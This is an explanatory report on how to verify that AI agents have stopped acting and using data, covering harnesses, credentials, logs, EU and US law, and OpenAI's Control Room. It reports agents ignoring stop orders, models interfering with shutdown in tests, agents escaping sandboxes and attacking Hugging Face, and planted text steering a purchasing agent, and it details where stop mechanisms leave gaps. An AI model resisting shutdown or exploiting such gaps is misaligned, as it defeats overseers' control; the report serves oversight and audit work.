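# Verifying that AI agents stop acting and stop using data when required

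## What has to happen for an AI agent to have stopped?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, such as searching files, sending messages, placing orders or changing records. The organisation that uses it, the deployer, sometimes needs it to stop because a manager orders it, a budget runs out, or the owner of some data no longer allows its use. The agent's window may then show no activity while work it started earlier continues on other computers. Verifying a stop means establishing, from logs and other records, whether the actions or the use of data ended when they had to. Much of the research on this consists of preprints from 2026, often by one author or a small team, and other groups have yet to replicate most of the results.

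### The parts of a purchasing agent

Purchasing is a convenient example because companies already hand parts of it to agents. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. The example here is a simpler, invented agent that works for a wholesaler of cleaning supplies. It monitors stock, reads the price lists that suppliers send, and orders goods when they run low.

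The agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot order anything by itself. When the model produces a request for 200 boxes of gloves, an ordinary program called the harness has to carry it out. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs the tools that the reply calls for, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is done. The tools are the individual functions the harness can run, here "read a supplier file", "place an order", "send an email" and "pay an invoice". Most of them need a credential, a digital key or token that lets the agent use an account or service. The agent also has a memory, made up of notes and extracts from earlier work that the harness stores and later feeds back to the model.

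It can also hand tasks to sub-agents. In *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket chains, one agent drafts purchase orders and passes them to another, which sends them to suppliers and handles the confirmations. A person sees the drafts at the same time and can approve them. Passing on a task together with the permission to do it is called delegation. The agent's work also involves services that the wholesaler does not run, such as the supplier's ordering portal and the payment service.

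Each of these parts can halt while the others continue. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, notes that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that holds the credentials, so closing an account or cutting a connection works whatever the model produces. For the same reason, a model's statement that it has stopped does not close an account or cancel an order. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* states that an instruction to stop is worth little while the agent can still use its tools.

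*ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into a task already under way, gives the agent a way to verify the request's signature, and records whether the agent halts or continues. A good score is evidence that the model complies when asked, but it doesn't show whether a sub-agent on another server is still confirming an order.

### What can require a stop

A stop condition is an event after which the agent may no longer do a stated thing. The plainest kind is a person's order, and even that can go wrong in two ways. The order may come from the wrong person: Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. Or the right person gives the order and nothing happens. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to stop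 deleting her email, and it went on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer itself. (The account comes second-hand, from a blog post, SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).)

An agent has to stop when its permission expires, even if nobody orders it to. If the wholesaler grants purchasing rights until 30 June, the agent has to stop buying at midnight, whether or not anyone is at work. The rights end in practice if the services the agent uses check the expiry date.

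Crossing a limit can also stop an agent automatically. Joshi's own harness ends a turn, one stretch of work between a person's message and the return of control, after about 100 steps, and a spending cap can end it too. Other limits hold back a single action and leave the agent running. In a scenario from *Think Before You Act* (2026), a purchase order for $45,000 exceeds a threshold of $10,000, so the system suspends it and asks a manager, who approves it. However, a limit restricts only the quantity it measures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. Text planted on a vendor's catalogue page steers it away from a rival vendor, and it places forty orders at twenty per cent above the market price before the monthly review. The cap doesn't stop these orders because each one is below it.

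It is harder to tell when a purpose is finished. Suppose the wholesaler sets up the agent to restock for a spring sale. The purpose might end when the last delivery arrives, when the sale closes, or when the wholesaler has paid the last invoice. Unless someone wrote down beforehand which of these counts, an auditor has no time to measure from.

Consent is usually withdrawn by someone outside the company, and it usually concerns data. A supplier that let the agent read its confidential price list may withdraw that permission by emailing someone who cannot operate the agent. The wholesaler may keep ordering, even from that supplier, but may no longer use the list to do so. The law attaches duties to only some of these conditions, but the auditor needs a date and a scope for each one, and someone who can confirm both.

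### Stopping, deleting and undoing

Stopping an agent's actions means preventing further effects. An effect is a change outside the agent that the agent can no longer undo on its own. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the stop controls in agent software, places this change at what programmers call the commit point, such as when a mail system accepts an email for delivery or a request captures a payment. A draft order in the harness's working files becomes an effect only when the supplier's portal accepts it.

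An agent that has stopped acting may still be using data, because it can do so without changing anything outside itself. The supplier's price list starts as one file, but the harness may have copied extracts into memory, a search index may hold the full text, and a sub-agent may have its own copy. The agent could still run a nightly price forecast from any of these after losing every ordering credential. It could also stop using the list and continue to place orders.

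Deleting data is also different from ending its use. If the company deletes the original file but leaves the summary in memory, use continues. If it locks the file away because the bookkeepers need it to explain last year's invoices, use can end even though the whole list still exists. Evidence that the company no longer has the data therefore does not settle whether it still uses it, and vice versa.

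Stopping an agent also does not reverse what it has already done. Perez lists what no halt can undo: messages sent, orders and payments placed, calendar and database entries made, and other records changed. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, a business that stops an agent still has to find out whether a payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop, and halting changes to customer records leaves earlier changes in place.

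Undoing an action requires further action. Someone has to write to the supplier, cancel the glove order and ask for a refund, and an agent without credentials cannot do that. A manager who tells the agent to "stop and clean up" has therefore given two conflicting orders. The company has to decide which comes first, or give the cleanup to a person.

### Four moments

An agent's activity can end hours after someone orders it to stop. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the main reason in a discussion of test environments. By the time the agent stops, it may have delegated work, scheduled a later action or launched a program that keeps running without it. Stopping an agent therefore involves four moments that need separate times.

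- **The condition arises.** The limit is exceeded, the date passes, the supplier's email arrives.
- **The order is issued.** Someone, or an automatic rule, records the instruction that puts the condition into force. This is the stop order.
- **The order takes effect at each service.** Every service has its own time. The point after which a service refuses anything that relies on the withdrawn permission is its fence.
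- **The last effect lands.** After this, nothing more changes in the outside world as a result of the agent's work.

The following times, all invented, describe one Tuesday afternoon at the wholesaler.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:50 | The agent queues an invoice for payment. It can still cancel the payment until the payment service runs its batch at 16:00. |
| 14:00 | An order takes the month's spending past the agent's limit of €20,000. The condition arises. |
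| 14:06 | The purchasing manager notices the figure and issues a stop order. |
| 14:07 | The harness stops running tools, and the manager's screen shows "stopped". The company's own ordering system refuses the agent's credential. |
| 14:10 | The payment service refuses new instructions from the agent but leaves its queue alone. |
| 14:20 | A sub-agent on another server, with its own key, confirms an order at the supplier's portal. |
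| 14:31 | The supplier's portal refuses the sub-agent's key. |
| 16:00 | The payment service pays the queued invoice. The last effect lands. |

"The agent stopped at 14:07" is true of the harness, but the supplier's portal accepted the agent's delegated permission for another 24 minutes. By 14:31 no service would take a new instruction. If "stopped" means that the agent's work no longer changed anything, however, the agent had still not stopped, because money left the account at 16:00. The payment service had refused new requests without checking those already queued, so it had no fence for the queued invoice.

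An effect is late if it lands after the deadline by which the stop should have prevented it, and that deadline depends on when the clock starts. If the wholesaler's rule allows fifteen minutes from the stop order, the deadline is 14:21, so the sub-agent's confirmation at 14:20 is in time and only the payment is late. If the fifteen minutes run from the crossed limit, the deadline is 14:15 and both are late. The portal is in breach either way because it accepted the key until 14:31, even though nothing landed there after 14:20. Under Khan's stricter standard for agent software, which allows no grace period, no further effect of a run may land once whoever asked for the stop sees it confirmed. The manager saw the stop confirmed at 14:07, so the sub-agent's confirmation and the payment both violate that standard.

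Delays of this kind can be long in practice. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off, ran for two and a half hours. Gulf News describes OpenAI's response rule for its most severe monitoring alerts: staff should pause the activity unless they establish, within 30 minutes of being paged, that the alert is false. Because the 30 minutes start when staff are paged, the rule does not limit how long an agent can misbehave before then.

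### Logs and audits

A log is a series of dated entries that a program writes as it works. An entry for an order might include the time, the agent, the person it acted for, the tool, the supplier, the quantity and the permission it relied on. Joshi's harness keeps a transcript that it only adds to, and it is meant to record exactly one reason for the end of every turn, such as a normal finish, a press of Stop or a failure. Such entries can be unintentionally misleading. For example, Joshi warns that the harness may handle an error on the spot and record it as "completed", which makes the history look normal.

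The wholesaler's harness log for Tuesday ends at 14:07 with no sign of further activity. But the logs of the sub-agent and the supplier's portal show the confirmation, and the payment service's log shows the 16:00 payment.

A records-based audit tests a stated claim against records like these rather than relying on answers from the agent or its operator. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that the parties must fix four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. For the wholesaler, the claim might be that no order, payment or message relying on the purchasing agent's permissions took effect between 14:21 on Tuesday and midnight on Friday, as version 2 of the company's stop rule requires. The auditor would need the record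 of the run to establish what the agent did, because a settings page that lists the key as revoked shows only what the agent could do.

The audit then ends in one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a violation, as the 16:00 payment does. It is supported if the records capture every action the claim is about, a property called coverage, and all of those actions comply. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record, such as the supplier portal's lost log for Tuesday. Zhao backs the scheme with proofs under stated assumptions and a constructed teaching example, but reports no trial on a working agent.

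The three verdicts are not equally easy to reach. A single authentic entry can contradict a claim that an agent stopped, but supporting the claim requires showing that something did not happen, which leaves no entry. Zhao borrows a distinction from financial auditing between occurrence, meaning that the recorded events took place, and completeness, meaning that every event is in the record. A claim about a stop depends almost entirely on completeness. The harness log with nothing after 14:07 is consistent both with the agent having done nothing more that afternoon and with the events in the table, so an auditor who has only that log cannot tell which took place.

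## Which rules require an agent to stop, and do they require proof?

Few laws would require the wholesaler to have better evidence of a stop than its own harness log. European Union law requires providers to make some AI systems that can be interrupted and can keep logs, and it requires companies to stop using personal data in several situations, but it does not specify which records would prove that a stop happened. The most explicit requirement for proof is in a US bill that Congress has not passed.

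### The stop button and the logs in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its rules on stopping and logging cover only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, the management of workers, credit checks on individuals and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Acting independently does not by itself make an agent high-risk. The wholesaler's purchasing agent is therefore outside these rules however much it spends, but an agent that ranks job applicants for the same company would be covered.

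Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that its overseers can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The deployer must appoint those overseers and give them the training and authority they need. Because the rule concerns the ability to stop the system, a provider could comply with a button that worked in tests but was never pressed in operation. The test report would be the natural evidence of compliance.

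Perez objects that requirements of this kind rarely specify who may stop a system and when, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The safe state is especially unclear for an agent. Suppose the recruitment agent halts after sending half of its rejection emails, with the rest queued at an outside mail service. The Act does not specify whether the "system" that must halt includes that queue.

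Other articles of the Act require an actual stop. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the supervising authority, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 20 requires a provider that finds its system in breach of the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An auditor could use a deployer's notice to the authority to date the condition that required the stop, but not to establish when the agent stopped working.

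That evidence would have to come from the logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and deployers can spot risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act lists minimum log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and these include the start and end time of each use. It prescribes no entry for a stop order to the recruitment agent or for the agent's last email. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

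Providers and deployers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Six months can leave little time for an investigation when an incident is discovered late. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga says that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. After a delay like Google's, a company that deletes its logs after six months would have about two months left to examine them. The duty covers only logs that the provider or deployer controls, so it excludes the outside mail service's delivery log, which would show whether the queued rejections went out.

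None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for those built into products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to Leaseurope, a federation of the leasing industry. The regulation's introductory text attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. It also explains a narrower definition of "safety component", which excludes software that its provider intends only for efficiency, automation or convenience. For example, an agent that schedules a lift to shorten waiting times would not count as a safety component, but one intended to prevent accidents could.

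### When a company has to stop using personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. It protects data about identifiable people, so it covers only part of what the wholesaler holds. If a supplier withdraws permission to use its price list, contract and trade-secret law govern the prices, but the names and mobile numbers of the supplier's salespeople are personal data. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here that is the wholesaler. A company that hosts the agent's memory would be a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf.

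The GDPR does not prescribe the records in the last column below. They are examples of what an auditor could ask for.

| Article | When the duty arises | What the company has to do | A record that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A person withdraws consent | End the use that relied on the consent; earlier use stays lawful | The dated withdrawal, and a complete access log with no later use for that purpose |
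| 17 | For example, the company no longer needs the data, or consent was its only legal basis and the person has withdrawn it | Erase the data, unless an exception applies | A deletion entry for every place that held a copy |
| 18 | For example, a person disputes the data's accuracy, or needs the company to keep it for a legal claim | Keep the data but stop almost all other use | A dated restriction on the data, and refusals of later attempts to read it |
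| 21 | A person objects to use based on the company's legitimate interests or a public task, or to direct marketing | End the use unless the company shows compelling grounds; for direct marketing, always end it | The dated objection, the company's decision and the access log |
| 19 | The company corrects, erases or restricts data it has disclosed | Tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | The list of recipients and the dated notices |
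| 28 | A processor's service ends | The processor deletes or returns the data, as the controller chooses | The processor's deletion record, and the controller's audit of it |

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles. If a salesperson objects to marketing calls, the wholesaler must be able to show that it handled her number lawfully afterwards. This is probably the nearest thing in current EU law to a general duty to prove that use has ended. However, the controller does not have to fix in advance which records will count as proof, as it would under Zhao's method, or obtain any of them from an independent writer. The wholesaler could present its own harness log, and the authority would have to judge whether that was enough.

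The deadlines are also loose for software that works around the clock. A controller must erase data "without undue delay", and it has one month to tell the person what it has done about a request, or up to three months for complex or numerous requests. The month is a deadline for the reply and does not permit further use of the data. Still, an agent that runs every night could use a disputed phone number thirty times before the salesperson hears anything, and the reply she receives is only the company's own statement.

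Article 19 matters because agents pass data on. If the purchasing agent has given the number to a delivery company and the wholesaler later erases it, the wholesaler has to tell the delivery company. Proof that the wholesaler sent this notice satisfies the article, but it doesn't show that the delivery company's agent stopped using the number.

Article 28 requires the controller's contract with a processor to make the processor supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance and allow audits and inspections. The processor has to impose the same data-protection duties on any further processor it uses. The wholesaler could use these rights to inspect the company that hosts the agent's memory. But the host's duty to delete or return all personal data arises only when the service ends. If one salesperson objects while the service continues, the wholesaler has to instruct the host to remove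 her data, including from any indexes and summaries, and then check that it did.

Proving erasure can require keeping some personal data. An entry that records the deletion of a named person's number is still information about that person. The GDPR lets controllers keep data they need for a legal obligation or a legal claim. This may justify a short record of the deletion, but not a backup of the deleted number kept as proof.

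### California's audits of data brokers

California's Delete Act of 2023 adds an outside auditor for data brokers, which are companies that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to check a state platform for deletion requests at least every 45 days. They must delete the data of people who ask, direct their contractors to do the same, and keep deleting any new data about those people. From 1 January 2028, and every three years after that, each broker must be audited by an independent third party. It must keep the audit report for at least six years and give it to the state's privacy agency within five business days of a written request.

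The Delete Act is a plausible template for auditing data use, but it is untested because the first mandatory audits are more than a year away. It has several features that a rule for agents would need. The platform records the date of each request separately from the broker's own records, the broker's duty continues after the first deletion, and someone other than the broker checks the result. However, each audit after the first will have to cover about 24 deletion cycles, and the statute does not list the records that the auditor must examine. If a broker kept only its latest deletion report, an auditor could not determine whether it had complied during most of that period. The Act also does not address whether an agent stopped acting, and it does not treat a wholesaler that doesn't sell personal data as a broker.

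### What forty governance instruments leave out

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

All three gaps would have mattered in the wholesaler case described earlier. A coordination rule would have decided who had to tell the supplier's portal and the payment service about the stop order. Without a preservation rule, the sub-agent's operator could have deleted the log that showed the 14:20 confirmation. Without a restart rule, the manager could have switched the agent back on at 14:30, while the portal still accepted the sub-agent's key and the invoice was still in the queue.

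A government can also stop an AI system using laws that were not written for that purpose. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide relaunch on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the demonstrated way around its safeguards. Perez treats this as an example of the staged, evidence-based restart that existing stop rules almost entirely omit. However, an order to withdraw a model does not establish what happened to tasks that customers' agents had already handed to other services.

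He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each place where someone can halt it. Public authorities would gain emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure, and supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends. Both the proposals and the reading of the forty instruments are one scholar's work. The survey covers what the texts require, but not how often companies comply.

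### A US bill that would require proof

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems, and according to Perez, state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure rather than giving anyone the power to interrupt a system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would change this for the largest providers. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced on 23 July 2026 that he and Nathaniel Moran had introduced the bill in the House, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, lists it as under deliberation. The Senate has a related bill, but Perez wrote on 4 October that Congress had enacted no such law.

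Under the sponsor's text of 13 July, covered companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (the technical data it sends back about its operation). It would also have to notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order.

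In addition to that confirmation, the bill would require the Secretary to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Violations of the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime.

The bill would fill only some of the gaps that Perez found. It covers preservation at the provider, but not the logs of deployers or of the services an agent acts on. On coordination, it requires notices to users but doesn't require users to confirm that their agents have stopped. It sets no conditions for restart. It also applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, and to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. If the Secretary ordered the provider of the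 wholesaler's model to stop running it, the inspection would cover the provider's compliance, but an invoice already waiting at the payment service could still go out at 16:00.

The bill also defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but it excludes events during structured testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is arguable whether the bill would cover such a case, because the attack began during a test but reached a company outside it.

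California's executive order of 18 September 2026 calls for ongoing independent verification. A governor's executive order mainly directs state agencies, so it does not by itself require a private company such as the wholesaler to stop an agent or prove that it did.

### The joint US guide to agent incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on 16 October 2026 by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), is mainly about testing. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to deployers. The guide uses the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order directs agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue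 AI Incident Response Practices*.

The agencies advise organisations to build ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, set out responses to defined scenarios and enforce those responses automatically, and run drills. They also recommend mapping and restricting the ways an agent could persist, including copies of a model's weights and channels for running the model unmonitored.

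The guide covers preservation and restart in more detail than the bill does. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it recommends shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or are tampered with. It also recommends preserving the model weights and affected environments that an investigation needs, and checking that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that agents should have no access to the logs, and that after an incident staff should disable any passwords and keys an agent may have used. An organisation that followed this advice would have much of what an auditor needs, but the guide does not legally require anyone to produce it.

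The guide also covers incidents, not ordinary stops. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. Unauthorised financial transactions can qualify. Continuing to use a phone number after an objection, because no one told the sub-agent, probably would not. The definition also excludes actions that result from an attacker's planted instructions. In all of these cases, the wholesaler would need evidence that the agent had stopped.

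The guide names the model, the harness, the host computer and the network as layers to monitor. The Mitiga executive criticizes it in TechRadar for leaving out the identity systems that issue and check an agent's credentials. He argues that deployed agents act through those systems, and that those systems' logs are independent evidence because the agent does not write them. His company has an interest in security monitoring, but the wholesaler's case supports his point, because the credential log of the supplier's portal would record that the portal still accepted the sub-agent's key until 14:31.

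## Where can a running agent be stopped, and what does each stop leave running?

Someone can stop the wholesaler's agent at the model, the harness, the supply of model output, the credentials, the network or the services that receive the agent's requests, but each stop leaves something running. On the Tuesday described earlier, the manager ordered the agent stopped at 14:06, and no single stop would have prevented both the sub-agent's confirmation at 14:20 and the payment at 16:00.

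| Where the stop applies | How it works | What an auditor can observe | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Someone sends a message telling the model to request no more actions | The model's reply, and no new tool requests in the harness log | The tool call in progress and all earlier work; the model may also ignore the message |
| Harness | An operator ends the program or blocks further tool calls | The end of the process in the computer's own records, and a last entry in the harness log | Programs the harness launched, sub-agents on other servers, timers, queued jobs |
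| Model output | Whoever runs the model refuses the agent's requests for text | Dated refusals at the model service | The harness and other ordinary code, including actions the model requested earlier |
| Credentials | An administrator withdraws the agent's keys | The withdrawal, and refusals at each service that checks the key | Services that reuse an earlier check of the key, keys held by sub-agents, accepted requests |
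| Network | A firewall blocks the agent's connections | Blocked attempts in the firewall log | Programs inside the blocked area, work on other networks, requests already sent |
| Receiving service | The service refuses new requests and cancels queued ones | Refusals and cancellations, next to the service's list of completed transactions | Work at every other service |

### Instructions to the model

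The easiest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, which anyone who can write to it can do. A compliant model then requests no more tools. But some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, according to Clubic's *Le responsable d'OpenAI veut un "bouton d'arrêt d'urgence"*, so an instruction alone is weak evidence that an agent has stopped. In its August 2026 advice on agents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly tells organisations not to rely on the model's built-in safety features, according to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026).

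### Stopping the harness

Ending the harness prevents new tool calls, whatever the model outputs. But child processes, which are separate programs the harness started, can keep running. For example, if the agent had used the harness to run a script that emails forty suppliers, the script can go on sending emails. A timer set in the computer's scheduler can also restart the agent the next morning.

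Operators often choose a gentler stop that lets current work finish, but the names of these controls can mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a harness for testing models and lists its commands in *Control Channel*. "Drain" starts no new test items but lets those under way finish. "Pause", which is separate from "cancel", also starts no new items, but it holds those under way only if the operator adds the option "--now". If the wholesaler's harness worked this way, the agent could still place an order at 14:09 after an entry that read "paused at 14:07".

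The same list includes a command that writes finished items to the log immediately. Otherwise the harness holds some of them in a temporary buffer, so an operator who kills such a harness could lose the record of its last few actions.

### Refusing model output: OpenAI's Control Room

An agent cannot decide on new actions once its model stops producing output. OpenAI used a broad version of this stop after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It paused its most advanced models in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each run before letting it continue.

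On 9 November it announced a system that can stop one job at a time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the model workloads on its research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code registers with Control Room and receives a job identifier. The registration links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the run is safe enough to go ahead.
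2. The code sends this identifier with every request to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission, and generates output only if it does.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends an instruction to Control Room, which marks the identifier as stopped.
5. At the next check Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses the request.

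Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the engines because research code is scattered across teams and changes often, while the engines have fewer and more uniform code paths. With the check there, the stop works even if the job's own code is faulty or does not comply, and it covers every model that the job uses under the same identifier.

The announcement says that Control Room halts output within 35 seconds of "a decision to intervene". A more exact statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, counts the 35 seconds from when Control Room receives the instruction. That excludes any time staff spend noticing a problem, discussing it and sending the instruction. If they used the full 30 minutes that the response rule described earlier allows for a severe alert, the model could keep producing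 output for 30 minutes and 35 seconds after the alert reached them. A monitor that sends the instruction itself would avoid most of that wait. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second model watches the training of every frontier model and can send the instruction itself.

The 35-second delay comes from cached authorisations. An engine that checked a job a few seconds ago can reuse the stored answer instead of checking again. This keeps the traffic manageable, but the engine may then act on a permission that someone has since withdrawn. An agent that requests an order every five seconds could request seven more in 35 seconds. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

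In the published sequence, the permission check comes before the engine fulfils a request, so the check alone would not interrupt a long answer already under way. OpenAI's stated maximum implies that such an answer also ends within 35 seconds, which would be worth testing with a deliberately long request.

If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it works again, which engineers call failing closed. At launch, this rule applied to research on frontier models, and The Insider reported that OpenAI would extend it to the remaining research within days. The drawback is that a fault in one service can halt every job at once.

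After Control Room stops a job, the job's code keeps running but can no longer get model output through the controlled engines, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. That code could still carry out an action the model requested before the stop, or leave a child process running. Stopping a job by its identifier also doesn't revoke the agent's keys to other services or cancel requests those services have already accepted. Control Room doesn't cover the models OpenAI serves to customers. Raj reports that the company has separate tools to take down a deployment of those models.

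The wholesaler therefore could not have used it. If its model provider had offered customers the same mechanism, and the manager's instruction had arrived at exactly 14:06, the purchasing agent would have stopped receiving output by 14:06:35, as would the sub-agent if it shared the identifier. A sub-agent cut off this way could still have confirmed the order at 14:20 if an ordinary program sent its confirmations, but not if it needed the model to write them. The payment would have gone out at 16:00 either way.

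The refusals are better evidence than a silent harness log because each one records that a job requested output at a certain time and did not get it. An absence of refusals is harder to interpret, since the job may have ended or may have switched to a model outside the system. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider. But OpenAI operates both the jobs and the service that records the refusals, so an outsider would not have an independent record. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own claim, and CIOL reports that the company has published neither independent test results nor figures on how often it has used the system.

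Customers of a model service may have weaker evidence that a request has stopped. *unexpected behavior in background responses api* (Sanjeet, 2025) reports cancelling a background request to a model on Microsoft's Azure service. A few minutes later, the service listed the request as completed and supplied the full response. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum called this a known limitation, but Microsoft did not confirm it there. The late text changes nothing outside the service unless a harness acts on it, so a well-designed harness would discard any response to a request it had cancelled.

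### Withdrawing credentials and cutting the network

Withdrawing a credential stops an agent only at services that check the credential. Services can cache the result of a check, as OpenAI's engines do, which is one possible reason the supplier's portal accepted the sub-agent's key until 14:31. The sub-agent also had its own key, and withdrawing the main agent's key does not necessarily affect a key that the main agent has passed on.

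It helps if the agent has its own account. According to Heaton, the NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity. If the purchasing agent used the manager's account, withdrawing the key would also lock the manager out, perhaps just when she needed to cancel an order. The records also would not distinguish her orders from the agent's.

The NCSC advises organisations to be able to halt an agent's activity immediately when someone detects or reports an incident, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. It also recommends always running agents in a sandbox that controls what they can communicate with on the same computer and over the network. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the measures for halting an agent include restricting its network access and its links to the infrastructure that runs the model. Restricting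 the links to the model has the same result as refusing model output, but the deployer can do it without the provider's help, for example by blocking the model service's address. The advice is interim, and Heaton notes that formal guidance will replace it.

A network block stops only the traffic it was designed to stop. The Insider reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses, and that OpenAI had disconnected the models from the internet when it resumed training on 1 October. A block at the wholesaler's office would also have missed the sub-agent, because it ran on another server.

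A complete block can also damage the evidence. If the harness sends copies of its log to an outside store, cutting every connection stops the copies too, and later entries exist only on the suspect machine. The manager may lose her own connection to the payment service. A better block would keep connections open for the log and for the people handling the stop, and cut the agent off from everything else.

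### Stopping at the receiving service

Once a request has left the wholesaler, only the service that receives it can cancel it. The payment service could have removed the invoice from its queue at any time before 16:00. Its log would then have contained the cancellation, and the day's completed payments would have shown that the money had not left. These records are the most direct evidence of a stop because they come from the place where the effect would have occurred. But someone has to contact every service separately, and any service the wholesaler forgets will carry on.

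The service also has to be able to identify which requests come from the agent. Professional Security reports that the NCSC asks organisations whose agents communicate with third-party systems to make the source as easy as possible for others to identify. A supplier that can recognise the agent's requests can refuse them and still accept an urgent order from the wholesaler's staff.

### What commercial kill switches cut

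Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have developed kill switches after this year's incidents, according to The Indian Express. A buyer can't tell from the name "kill switch" which of the six places the switch acts on.

According to ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, deactivating a trigger (the event that starts an agent) prevents the agent from starting again while staff investigate, and switching an agent's status to "Off" prevents new runs. In describing these controls, the company does not claim that either one ends a run already in progress. It lists a separate kill switch for agents' execution plans and a central console from which administrators can pause or disable an agent.

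For the wholesaler, a switch that only prevents new runs would have been a weaker stop than the one the manager used. If pressed at 14:06, it would have let the harness keep ordering until its current run ended.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has argued for building a stop switch into the chips themselves, out of the model's reach, Clubic reported in 2025. Such a switch would be harder for a model to get around than one in software, but it would still cut off only the model's output. An invoice already queued on the payment service's computers would go out anyway.

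### When an abrupt stop does harm

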